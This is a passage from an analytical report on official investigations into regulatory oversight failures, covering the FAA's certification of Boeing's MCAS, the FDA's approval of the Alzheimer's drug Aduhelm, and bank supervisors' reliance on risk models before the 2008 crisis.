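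On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the stabilizer moved on its own. The remedy, cutting power to the stabilizer, stops MCAS but leaves the stabilizer where MCAS has put it. The crew must then turn a wheel by hand to move it back. The wheel is harder to turn when the aircraft is flying faster or the stabilizer has moved further. The review team warned that the force needed could become significant if pilots took longer to react than Boeing had assumed.

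In a December 2018 analysis, which the House committee made public a year later, the FAA estimated that leaving the software unchanged would lead to about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. The agency nevertheless allowed the aircraft to fly while Boeing redesigned MCAS, with a target date of 12 April 2019.

The decision looks less strange given that the estimate covered decades of flying by thousands of aircraft, most of which Boeing had not yet built. If the aircraft then in service made up a tenth of the eventual fleet, the same rate per aircraft would mean about one crash every 25 years, or a roughly 2 per cent chance of one in the five months until the fix was due. An official might accept that risk, especially if grounding the fleet seemed drastic.

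The accuracy of such a calculation depends on its assumptions about how often a sensor will fail and how many crews will respond correctly. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. Two crashes within two years of the aircraft's entry into service suggest that the true risk was much higher than the FAA had estimated.

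The FAA did not examine MCAS in detail until January 2019, almost two years after certifying it. Several of its certification engineers told the Inspector General that this was when they first got a full picture of how the software worked. In a draft report, FAA staff concluded that an independent reviewer of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood MCAS or its interactions with other systems. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed, and they never finalised it because they considered it "overtaken by events". According to HSToday's summary of a later audit, the Inspector General found that the FAA's steps after the crashes were in line with its usual process for assessing risk, but this does not show that the process was adequate.

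### How the investigators read the evidence

The House staff blamed a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and regulatory capture at the FAA. Their evidence of concealment includes the decision to keep MCAS from pilots, the simulator result and the broken alert. Their evidence of capture, such as the dispute over the rudder cable, mostly concerns other parts of Boeing's aircraft. It does not show that FAA managers overruled their experts on MCAS, and few of those experts knew enough about the system to object.

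Republican leaders on the same committee read the Inspector General's timeline differently. In a statement published as AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, they stressed that the FAA had followed its certification process and had based its decisions on assumptions that it and Boeing now needed to reconsider. But staff working for the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee also criticized the agency, concluding that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the Inspector General's review of the crashes. They also concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when the FAA was recertifying the aircraft, which would mean that the problem with the reaction-time data continued after the crashes.

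The Joint Authorities Technical Review focused on how information about MCAS reached the FAA. Because Boeing had certified the 737 MAX as a change to an existing aircraft, many of its documents were revisions of older ones, and the description of MCAS was spread across them. Boeing had not updated its certification plans and some of its safety documents to cover the low-speed version of MCAS. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, which omitted important assumptions and arrived too late to influence the design. The review concluded that the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS", but that disconnected groups had each received only part of the information.

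It also found that the FAA had too few people. The office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's ODA unit. Each of Boeing's aircraft programmes had two FAA technical staff, some of them new engineers with little certification experience. Comparing the size of the FAA office with that of the ODA unit somewhat exaggerates the mismatch, since an overseer does not need to repeat all the work, but the same FAA engineers also had to check whatever the agency had not delegated.

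Most aviation authorities delegate, and the team thought that the amount of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. For MCAS, it believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. If the agency's technical staff had understood the software, they would probably have demanded a special analysis, because Boeing was using the stabilizer in a way that the regulations were not written for. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose. The conclusions about MCAS are expert judgements about what would have happened, and some of the experts worked for the FAA, although none had taken part in certifying the aircraft.

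The review team finished in October 2019, before the minutes of Boeing's 2013 meeting came to light. It could see that the documents were fragmented, but it didn't know that Boeing employees had planned to make MCAS look like part of an older system. DeFazio and Larsen pointed this out when the FAA cited the review as a reason for not investigating the people involved.

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft had complied with the regulations. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that both had followed the established process, but that the process had still produced "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, partly because the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify which changes to an older aircraft were significant. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant,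 so the FAA did not focus on it. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

The House staff argued that a certification system that finds such an aircraft compliant needs repair. The claim of compliance is also open to question. Boeing never assessed MCAS against the rule on whether crews can safely use cockpit equipment, because it had decided that the rule did not apply. The international team could not work out how the autopilot met one current requirement. It also suspected that MCAS and related functions might count as a system for identifying stalls, in which case their vulnerability to a single failure would not have met accepted FAA guidance. On questions like these, a finding of compliance meant that the FAA, or Boeing employees acting on its behalf, had accepted Boeing's interpretation of the rules.

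### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had given deceptive information about MCAS to the FAA group that sets pilot training, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Because the case concerned what Boeing told that group, it did not settle whether Boeing had also deceived the engineers who assessed the design.

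The department concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive, that it had not involved many employees and that senior managers had not assisted it. DeFazio and Larsen disputed this. They pointed out that several people had taken part in the 2013 meeting, that the minutes identified none of them as technical pilots, and that avoiding simulator training was a design goal set at the top of the programme. That goal gave many employees a reason to play down MCAS, but it does not prove that senior managers knew how they were doing so.

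Prosecutors indicted Forkner in October 2021 on charges of deceiving the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. A jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022. The verdict means that prosecutors did not prove criminal fraud beyond reasonable doubt, but it does not refute the evidence that the training staff lacked the information they needed. No other individual faced criminal charges over that lack of information. The FAA took no action against individuals either, and cited the Justice Department's investigation as one of its reasons.

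In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal that December. In 2025 the department instead asked him to dismiss the case, under a new agreement in which Boeing committed more than $1.1 billion to fines, compensation and safety improvements. *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025) reports that O'Connor granted the request in November 2025, although he disagreed with it. The company was never tried, so no court has tested the wider claims about who at Boeing knew what.

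### Concealment, poor communication or lack of expertise

The investigations support all three explanations, but not equally. Deliberate downplaying by Boeing probably did the most harm before certification. It began early, while the FAA was deciding what to examine, and the minutes of the 2013 meeting show that it was intentional. Most of it was selective emphasis, since MCAS did build on speed trim. Later, Boeing withheld the revised hazard assessment, the simulator result and the fact that the alert was broken. The rules allowed it to keep the assessment and the simulator result to itself, which helps to explain why it received so little punishment.

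However, FAA pilots knew about the 2016 change to MCAS, so concealment cannot explain why the agency's engineers missed it. Boeing would hardly have let those pilots fly the new version if it had been trying to hide it from the whole agency. The engineers missed the change because communication failed, both between Boeing and the FAA and within the FAA. If the FAA had communicated better internally, its engineers would have known that MCAS had become more powerful, and they might then have kept the review for themselves. They still would not have had the simulator result, which Boeing had never sent.

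It is harder to say how much expertise the FAA lacked. Its engineers can hardly be blamed for misjudging a design that nobody had fully described to them, and in 2016 their shortage of time and staff probably mattered more than any shortage of skill. Pilots' reaction times are the exception, because the FAA had few specialists in how people interact with machines and the four-second assumption came from its own guidance. An FAA engineer who had received every Boeing document might still have accepted that figure.

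By January 2019, after the first crash, the FAA knew how MCAS worked and had estimated that the fault would keep causing crashes, yet it still relied on pilots to recognise the problem and correct it in time. If Boeing had been more candid, the first crash might well not have happened. By the time of the second crash, the FAA had most of the information it needed and had misjudged the risk.

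## Official investigations: the approval of Aduhelm

The FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug from the American company Biogen, in June 2021. It was not missing important data, unlike the FAA, which never received from Boeing some of the results that would have exposed the danger of MCAS. The FDA held the records of individual patients, its own statisticians had reanalysed them, and nobody had hidden the failure of one of the two main trials. The dispute was over how to analyse the data and how closely the agency had worked with Biogen on that analysis.

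Most of what is known about the approval from the inside comes from *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The committees' staff investigated for 18 months and reviewed more than 500,000 pages. They also obtained an unpublished review that the FDA had made of its own conduct in spring 2021.

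### Two identical trials, two results

Aduhelm is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believe that amyloid drives the disease, but drugs aimed at it had a poor record. *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (Emerson, 2022), a biostatistician's critique of the approval, counted 244 Alzheimer's compounds that failed between 2002 and 2014, 26 of which targeted amyloid.

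In 2015 Biogen began two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 patients in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease. Patients received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo every four weeks for 18 months. To measure decline, a clinician interviewed each patient and someone who knew the patient, then scored six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe impairment), for a maximum total of 18.

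Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019, after a planned interim analysis of the pooled data up to December 2018 predicted that they would fail. In October 2019, after analysing a larger dataset, Biogen announced that EMERGE had succeeded.

In EMERGE, scores rose by 1.74 points on placebo and by 1.35 on the high dose, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*. The difference of 0.39 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.69) amounts to 22 per cent less decline. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did 0.03 points worse than those on placebo. *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* gives a confidence interval for that trial from 0.33 points worse to 0.26 better. The low dose made no significant difference in either trial.

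Even the favourable result was small. The average benefit over 18 months was less than half a point, the smallest change a clinician can record in any one of the six areas. Associated Press' *FDA panel reviews 1st new Alzheimer's drug in 2 decades* (2020) noted that it was unclear what this would mean for a patient's ability to live independently or recognise relatives.

Biogen attributed the difference between the trials to dosing. It at first limited carriers of APOE4, a gene variant that makes brain swelling on the drug more likely, to 6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but raised their high dose to 10 partway through. The trials enrolled patients at different rates, so more of the high-dose group received full dosing in EMERGE (29 per cent) than in ENGAGE (22 per cent), according to *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer’s disease*. ENGAGE patients who had at least 14 infusions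 of the high dose seemed to do about as well as those in EMERGE.

The gap in dosing looks too small to explain the gap in results. If only fully dosed patients benefited, each would have needed a benefit of about 1.34 points (0.39 ÷ 0.29) to produce EMERGE's average of 0.39 points. The same benefit for 22 per cent of the group in ENGAGE would have produced an average of about 0.30 points, but ENGAGE found no benefit. In the memorandum explaining its decision, the FDA (2021) called lower exposure to the drug a "small but contributing factor".

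Singling out the patients who received the most drug is also risky. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start of a trial, but the patients who complete 14 infusions are those who tolerated the drug and stayed in the trial. They might have declined more slowly than other patients even on a placebo.

After seeing the results, FDA reviewers offered other explanations, which conflicted. Some found that ENGAGE's high-dose group happened to contain more patients who declined unusually fast, which could have hidden a real benefit. The agency's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, found signs that EMERGE's placebo patients had declined faster after the change in dosing, which could have made the drug appear to work when it did not.

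### Choosing the better trial afterwards

The FDA normally wants a second successful trial because a useless drug can beat placebo by luck in one. If the chance of that is 2.5 per cent in any one trial, a useless drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance (0.025²) of succeeding in both of two trials and about a 1 in 20 chance (1 − 0.975²) of succeeding in at least one. A regulator that accepts the better of two trials is therefore 79 times as likely to approve a useless drug as one that insists on both.

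Drugs that work sometimes fail a trial, so a split result (one success and one failure) does not prove that a drug is useless. Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs in two trials each, and that 100 of the drugs work. Suppose also that each trial detects a working drug 80 per cent of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 2.5 per cent of the time. About 32 of the working drugs and 44 of the useless ones will have split results. On these assumptions, a drug with a split result has a 42 per cent chance of working.

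The risk of a false positive rises further when analysts also look through subgroups. Another trial is the usual way to resolve such doubts, and Massie called for one.

### A year of joint analysis

At a conference in Philadelphia in May 2019, two months after Biogen stopped the trials, its head of research described the findings to Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. At a formal meeting in June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together in a "working group". Over the following year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, according to the congressional staff.

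The FDA had reasonable grounds for some of this collaboration. It often advises sponsors, the data were unusually complicated, and the interim analysis might have ended the development of a drug that worked. The agency's internal review concluded that the contacts were appropriate given the need for treatments, although the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects". The review cited Dunn's view that EMERGE might be "a home run". But the congressional staff pointed out that the FDA had agreed to the joint work before anyone had done the analyses needed to support such optimism.

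The FDA's statisticians took part in the working group at first. In September 2019 their reviewer told colleagues that the data did not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness. From around October, after they had raised concerns, the statisticians received no more invitations. Dunn, who attended at least 45 of the group's meetings and helped the applicant develop its case, later signed the approval memorandum.

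The FDA also failed to keep proper records. Biogen wrote up the working group's meetings and emailed its notes to the agency, and at least 66 calls and email exchanges had no official record.

### The shared briefing document and the committee's vote

In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts for advice on Biogen's application for Aduhelm. The agency and the company normally write separate briefing papers for such meetings. For Aduhelm they wrote one together, which the FDA had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's responses. In October the agency asked Biogen to take a paragraph written by FDA staff and move it into the company's part of the document.

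The statisticians saw a draft of the joint document only two or three days before their comments were due. The FDA's internal review found that the final version gave their views too little weight, and that the agency should not have used a joint document while its own reviewers disagreed.

The committee heard the dissent anyway. Massie presented his analysis, and members repeatedly referred to it, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. Members then voted on four questions:

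| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed without regard to ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the analyses, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

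The first question favoured the drug by asking members to ignore the failed trial, yet only one of the 11 voted yes.

### The switch to accelerated approval

The FDA kept considering the drug for standard approval until April 2021, when an internal council of senior experts also responded unfavourably. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval instead. Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on a measure that is "reasonably likely to predict" benefit, provided that the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. The measure in this case was the reduction in amyloid plaque, which Aduhelm had achieved in every trial.

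Neither the outside committee nor the internal council had considered this option. Dunn had told the committee in November that the FDA was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit. In guidance published in 2018, the agency had also found no sufficiently reliable evidence that such a measure would predict benefit. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, it is better for a regulator to commit to its standard before the research starts, but the FDA changed its position after seeing the results.

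The FDA's own experts disagreed about whether to approve the drug. The clinical reviewer and the clinical pharmacology team had both recommended standard approval. The pharmacology team's simulations suggested that the overall pattern of results would be practically impossible if the drug had no effect. Massie opposed approval, and the head of the biostatistics office told senior colleagues that the evidence did not support approval of any kind. On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved the drug, and three members of the outside committee resigned in protest.

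### The FDA's defence

Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021) set out the agency's reasoning in *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*. They accepted that the trials had not convincingly shown a benefit for patients, but argued that EMERGE strongly suggested one and that Congress had created accelerated approval for this kind of uncertainty. Patients lose brain function that they can't regain, and many had told the agency that they would accept some doubt in return for earlier treatment. No new Alzheimer's drug had reached the market since 2003.

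The harder question was whether clearing amyloid predicted a benefit. The FDA's pharmacology team compared Aduhelm with six other antibodies and found that drugs that removed more plaque tended to slow decline more, while those that removed little or none had failed. This evidence was relevant and did not depend on Biogen's two trials. But the agency also cited EMERGE's clinical results as a reason to trust the amyloid measure, after deciding that those results were too uncertain to justify standard approval.

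ENGAGE presented a more serious problem, because its high-dose patients lost plaque without declining any more slowly. The FDA acknowledged that this group was the exception to the pattern across Aduhelm's trials, and that the link between plaque and decline was weaker in individual patients than in group averages. Its pharmacologists, however, thought that comparisons between individuals were unreliable. The memorandum stated that using accelerated approval to rescue a failed trial is typically inappropriate, but it considered Aduhelm different because the FDA also had some evidence of a clinical benefit.

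The drug also carried risks. Brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in 41 per cent of patients on the highest dose, against 10 per cent on placebo. Most of these patients had no symptoms, and the FDA considered serious cases rare, but patients would run the risk even if the drug did not help them.

### What the investigators concluded

The House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce found that the approval process was "rife with irregularities". Their staff recommended that the FDA record all substantive contacts with sponsors, set rules for joint briefing documents and update its guidance on Alzheimer's drugs. According to ABC News, the FDA replied that it had based its decision on a scientific evaluation of the data and had already started making changes.

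The staff also criticised the drug's label. The trials had enrolled only people with mild disease, but the FDA proposed a label that covered everyone with Alzheimer's. Biogen employees worried that the company had no evidence of safety or benefit in patients with more advanced disease, and the company apparently did not pass these concerns on to the FDA. This is the closest the case came to concealment, although the FDA already knew which patients had been in the trials. A month after the approval, following public criticism, the agency narrowed the label at Biogen's request.

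The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, later examined 24 accelerated approvals. Its report, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, identified problems with three, including Aduhelm. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers, its advisory committees or both, and for two it had considered analyses outside the sponsor's original plan. The agency's files on Aduhelm showed only 13 meetings with Biogen, according to *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals* in Becker's Hospital Review.

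BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) reported that the review did not uncover malfeasance or systemic problems. Three in 24 is not a reliable rate for all accelerated approvals, because the Inspector General deliberately included Aduhelm in the sample. The review also did not judge whether the approvals were scientifically sound, a question the Inspector General had excluded from the start.

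### What later amyloid drugs add

Later trials have strengthened the FDA's case for amyloid. In a trial of 1,795 patients, lecanemab, another antibody, from Biogen and the Japanese company Eisai, slowed decline by 0.45 points (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67). The FDA saw these results as vindicating its approach, according to Pink Sheet's *Biogen’s Aducanumab Falls Hard At Panel Review*.

Lecanemab's success does not show that Aduhelm works, because lecanemab is a different antibody and its success does not explain why Aduhelm's ENGAGE trial failed. Roche's gantenerumab, which also targets amyloid, failed in two trials in 2022. The FDA could answer that some antibodies remove too little plaque to help, as it had argued about earlier failures, but patients in ENGAGE did lose plaque. Lecanemab's success came from a large trial with a clear result on the main clinical scale, the kind of evidence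 Aduhelm's critics had wanted before approval.

### Europe, Medicare and the drug's withdrawal

The European Medicines Agency reviewed the same two trials and recommended against approval in December 2021, finding that their results conflicted and that nobody had established a link between clearing amyloid and clinical improvement. Biogen withdrew its application in April 2022, before the agency had finished re-examining its recommendation, according to Pink Sheet's *Aducanumab Accelerated Approval Reflects US FDA Flexibility*. The FDA had more detailed data than the European agency but was less cautious.

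Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, decides whether to pay for a treatment, not whether a company may sell it. In April 2022 it limited coverage of Aduhelm to patients in approved studies. Biogen had expected Medicare patients to make up more than 85 per cent of the drug's market. Some hospitals and insurers had already refused the drug. Biogen had initially priced it at $56,000 a year, then halved the price. Aduhelm brought in only $3 million in 2021, although Biogen had once projected peak sales of $18 billion a year.

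Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling Aduhelm, a decision that AJMC (2025) linked to Medicare's restrictions. The company also ended the trial that was meant to confirm the drug's benefit, so the conflict between the EMERGE and ENGAGE results remains unresolved. The FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to complete that trial, which meant patients could have taken the drug for eight years before anyone knew whether it helped them.

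Congress addressed such delays in December 2022 through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on their progress about every six months, and the agency can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the trial fails or the company does not carry it out diligently. These changes shorten how long an unproven drug can stay on the market, but they do not stop the FDA from switching to accelerated approval after a disappointing trial.

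The Act also created a council within the FDA to oversee accelerated approvals. The Inspector General recommended that the agency define when it must consult this council about a drug. Such a rule might have forced a wider discussion of a late switch like the one for Aduhelm. The FDA agreed to keep better records of its meetings with sponsors but rejected this recommendation, which the Inspector General closed as unimplemented in May 2026.

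## Official investigations: bank supervisors and risk models before 2008

The FDA judged Aduhelm on the results of finished trials, whereas bank supervisors first approved a bank's method of measuring risk and then relied on the figures it produced. In 2007 and 2008, as losses on US mortgages spread, several banks got into serious trouble while meeting their capital requirements. Later inquiries examined how the banks had measured their risks and how their supervisors had interpreted the results.

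### Which risks banks could model

This reliance differed by country and type of bank. From the late 1990s, supervisors in the main financial centres let large banks use internal models for trading risks (losses from changes in market prices). From 2007, approved European banks could use models for credit risk (the risk that borrowers fail to repay). *The Basel Accords* (Eubanks, 2006) reported that US regulators were still revising their plans while the European Union was already putting Basel II into effect.

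In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, created a voluntary programme that let large US investment banks calculate capital with their own models. These banks traded securities and did not depend on ordinary deposits.

| | Trading risks | Credit risks | Leverage limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial banks | Own models | Fixed weights from 1988 | Yes |
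| US investment banks in the SEC programme | Own models | Own models | No |
| Large European banks | Own models | Own models from 2007, if approved | Generally no |

Basel II's credit models therefore cannot explain the losses of American commercial banks, which had not yet adopted them.

### Value at risk

The main measure of trading risk was value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank should not exceed, with a given probability, over a given period. Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of bonds. It works out what those bonds would have gained or lost on each of the past 500 trading days and finds that the fifth-worst loss is $4 million. Since five days are 1 per cent of 500, the bank reports a one-day VaR of $4 million at 99 per cent confidence. It should expect to lose at least that much on two or three trading days a year, but VaR does not measure how much more it might lose on those days.

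The Basel rules required capital for a ten-day loss. Banks could estimate this by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, which gives about $12.6 million. Regulators then multiplied the result by at least three, as a margin for error, so this bank would need about $38 million of capital.

Now suppose the bank swaps its bonds for mortgage securities whose prices have barely moved for years, and the fifth-worst daily loss is only $100,000. The same calculation gives a capital requirement of just under $1 million. If the securities then lose 30 per cent of their value, the bank loses $300 million. The bank's arithmetic is correct, but the 500 days of data it used included no comparable fall.

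Mortgage securities were especially likely to look safe in calm years. Banks pooled loans and sold claims on the pool in layers, or tranches, with the lowest tranche taking the first losses. If the lower tranches absorb losses of up to 10 per cent of the pool, investors in the top tranche lose nothing until that point, then bear all further losses. A security's price history from years of rising house prices gives little warning of those losses.

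### UBS and its top-rated mortgage securities

UBS, the Swiss bank, wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a public summary of the regulator's investigation, attributes about $21.7 billion of this to "super senior" tranches. These were the claims paid first from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which repackaged other mortgage securities. UBS held about $50 billion of these tranches before the crisis, so it wrote down over 40 per cent of the amount held.

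UBS had created many of these securities itself and kept the top tranches because they paid too little interest to attract buyers. It had also bought $20.8 billion of them from others, according to its own report, quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. UBS could borrow cheaply and earn a small margin on each security, so the business was worthwhile only on a large scale.

The securities carried AAA ratings, the highest grade from credit-rating agencies, and UBS used these ratings in its risk measures. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article on Risk.net, the bank's VaR and its stress tests, which estimate losses in a chosen bad scenario, also relied on data from five years of growth. The Swiss regulator found that UBS had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. As a result, and in line with international practice, the positions required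 little capital.

UBS bought protection against losses on many of the securities, then left the hedged positions out of its main risk reports, which hid them from senior managers. But some of this protection covered losses only up to 2 to 4 per cent of a position's value. On a $1 billion holding with 3 per cent protection, a 20 per cent fall would have cost the bank $170 million, while the report would have shown no exposure.

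A simple cap on the size of the positions would have worked regardless of the models' results. UBS had discussed hard limits on its balance sheet since 2005 but did not introduce them until mid-2007. Most of the business lines involved also had no limit on the face value of their holdings.

The Commission found no evidence that risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it, or that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn bonuses. UBS's behaviour supports this finding, because managers who knew that the risk figures were badly wrong would have had good reason to sell. Instead, the bank kept adding super senior securities in the second quarter of 2007, although some competitors had been cutting back since the previous autumn.

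UBS had received internal warnings, however. Its analysts had published evidence that the market for subprime loans, made to riskier borrowers, was deteriorating, though they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. Internal auditors had pointed out that a CDO's protective lower tranches could disappear quickly. Senior managers asked for a closer look at the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

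The Commission nevertheless wrote that "no one could have foreseen" the crisis's practical effects and speed. It had some interest in this conclusion, since it had supervised UBS and acknowledged that supervisors had missed the risks too. Its investigation also started from an internal inquiry that it had required UBS to conduct. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, UBS's legal and internal audit departments prepared the bank's report with help from outside law firms and accountants. The Commission conducted its own interviews as well, and it held UBS responsible for a "grave omission" that broke Swiss banking law, but it took no action against individuals.

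By early 2008 UBS had removed its US mortgage positions from its daily VaR. The bank said VaR was not an adequate measure of such illiquid positions or a suitable tool for controlling them, Risk.net reported in *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*.

### Bear Stearns and the SEC

Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five investment banks that the SEC supervised under its 2004 programme, collapsed within a week in March 2008. JP Morgan bought it with financing support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that the bank had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements throughout. This finding relied on the bank's own figures, which the Inspector General did not recalculate.

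The investment banks had joined the programme partly because its capital rules were more favourable and partly because European rules required a supervisor for each bank's whole group. In return, they agreed to inspections, regular reports and a ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets of at least 10 per cent.

Bear Stearns passed this test with gross assets of about 33 times its shareholders' capital, so a fall of about 3 per cent in the value of its assets would have wiped out that capital. It could pass because the test weighted assets by risk. Ignoring differences in how the rules define capital, a bank with $3 of capital for every $100 of assets passes a 10 per cent test if the risk weights reduce those assets to $30.

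The SEC programme had no leverage limit. Before it began, the investment banks' broker-dealer subsidiaries had to keep debt below 15 times their net capital or meet an alternative test based on amounts that customers owed. This rule applied only to the subsidiaries, and they could choose either test, so the SEC had not removed a simple 15-to-1 limit on whole banks.

Bear Stearns's risk models were weakest in its main business, mortgages. When the bank joined the programme in 2005, its models did not seem to include basic influences on mortgage losses such as house prices, borrowers' credit scores and late payments. Its VaR did not capture the risk that investors would demand much higher returns on mortgages just above subprime quality. The bank added house prices to its mortgage models only towards the end of 2007, when many of its holdings had become hard to sell.

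Albert Kyle, a finance professor whom the Inspector General hired as an expert, found that traders and risk managers used different models. The bank used VaR more to report to regulators than to manage its own risks, which was contrary to the spirit of Basel II's "use test". The people who checked the models sat at the same desk as the traders, which may have helped them communicate but also made them less independent.

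The SEC knew about many of these weaknesses. Its staff had seen the bank's mortgage holdings grow and sometimes exceed the bank's internal limits, and they knew that nobody had finished reviewing the mortgage models. According to Kyle, in 2006 they identified the kinds of risk that would soon produce the subprime crisis. But they did not make the bank reduce its holdings, and Kyle found no record that they had discussed a collapse in both the quality of mortgages and the market for them.

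The SEC had also approved Bear Stearns and three of the other four banks before it finished inspecting them. It then let the banks' internal auditors do work that its rule reserved for external auditors. Three staff monitored each bank, and the whole programme had about 25 people.

An episode in June 2007, when two hedge funds managed by Bear Stearns collapsed, comes closer to a case of understated risk. The bank had lent to one of the funds against mortgage securities. The fund's investors could still gain if the securities recovered, but Bear Stearns would bear any further losses. Kyle argued that the bank should therefore have held at least as much capital as if it owned the securities, and thought it might have held less. He found no sign that the SEC had pressed the bank to hold more.

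### Bear Stearns ran out of lenders

The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, blamed Bear Stearns's collapse on a loss of confidence among lenders, not a shortage of capital. The programme's liquidity rule assumed that a bank might lose its unsecured loans for a year but could always borrow against good collateral. In March 2008 lenders refused to lend to Bear Stearns even against securities worth more than the loans. The bank had reported $21 billion of liquid funds earlier that month, more than four times what the SEC required.

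Regulators had written this assumption into the rule, and a more accurate VaR model would not have corrected it. Bear Stearns itself had been planning since 2006 for a crisis in which secured lending might dry up.

However, the Inspector General thought that a larger capital cushion might have kept lenders confident enough to lend, and noted that the bank's rising borrowing costs had already suggested doubts about its strength. SEC officials maintained that leverage and liquidity were not directly related. They also defended the bank's stress tests as consistent with industry practice. That may be true, but it does not show that the tests were adequate, because the whole industry underestimated the fall in house prices. The Inspector General did not try to establish what caused the collapse.

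Officials accepted 21 of the audit's 26 recommendations. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), Cox concluded that voluntary regulation did not work, because banks could leave the programme whenever they liked.

### Northern Rock

The case of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, shows that the timing of a model's approval can easily mislead. In the summer of 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank supervisor, allowed the lender to use its own credit models under Basel II. On 13 September the BBC reported that the bank had asked for emergency support, and the next day customers began queuing to withdraw their savings, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*.

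Such an approval could greatly reduce a mortgage lender's capital. Under the 1988 rules, a bank generally needed £4 of capital for every £100 of home loans. If its own model produced a risk weight of 15 per cent instead of the fixed 50 per cent, the bank would need only £1.20. Alliance and Leicester, another British lender, also expected its requirement to fall when the FSA cleared it to use the new rules, as Risk.net reported in *Alliance and Leicester to operate under Basel II rules*.

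In MPA's *Rising rates blamed for profit warnings*, Northern Rock's chief executive, Adam Applegarth, said the approval allowed the next stage of the bank's strategy to begin. Property Week reported that the bank also planned to raise its interim dividend by 30 per cent from the previous year.

But Northern Rock had built its business under the older rules, and the new model had little time to affect it. The bank relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets to fund its mortgages, and that funding dried up in August. The House of Commons Treasury Committee blamed the directors for this "reckless business model" and found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty. The approval still raises doubts about the FSA's judgement, since it gave the bank more freedom over capital when its funding was fragile.

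The FSA had also paid little attention to the bank. The Independent reported that the FSA's internal auditors counted eight supervisory meetings between January 2005 and 9 August 2007, five of them on the same day and two by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings over the corresponding period.

In 2010 the FSA fined former Northern Rock executives over figures that understated how many borrowers had fallen behind on their mortgages. Banks use such figures to estimate defaults, so a supervisor has reason to worry about a model built by a lender that misreports them. But the misreporting does not explain why Northern Rock ran short of funding in 2007.

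### The American trial run and the leverage ratio

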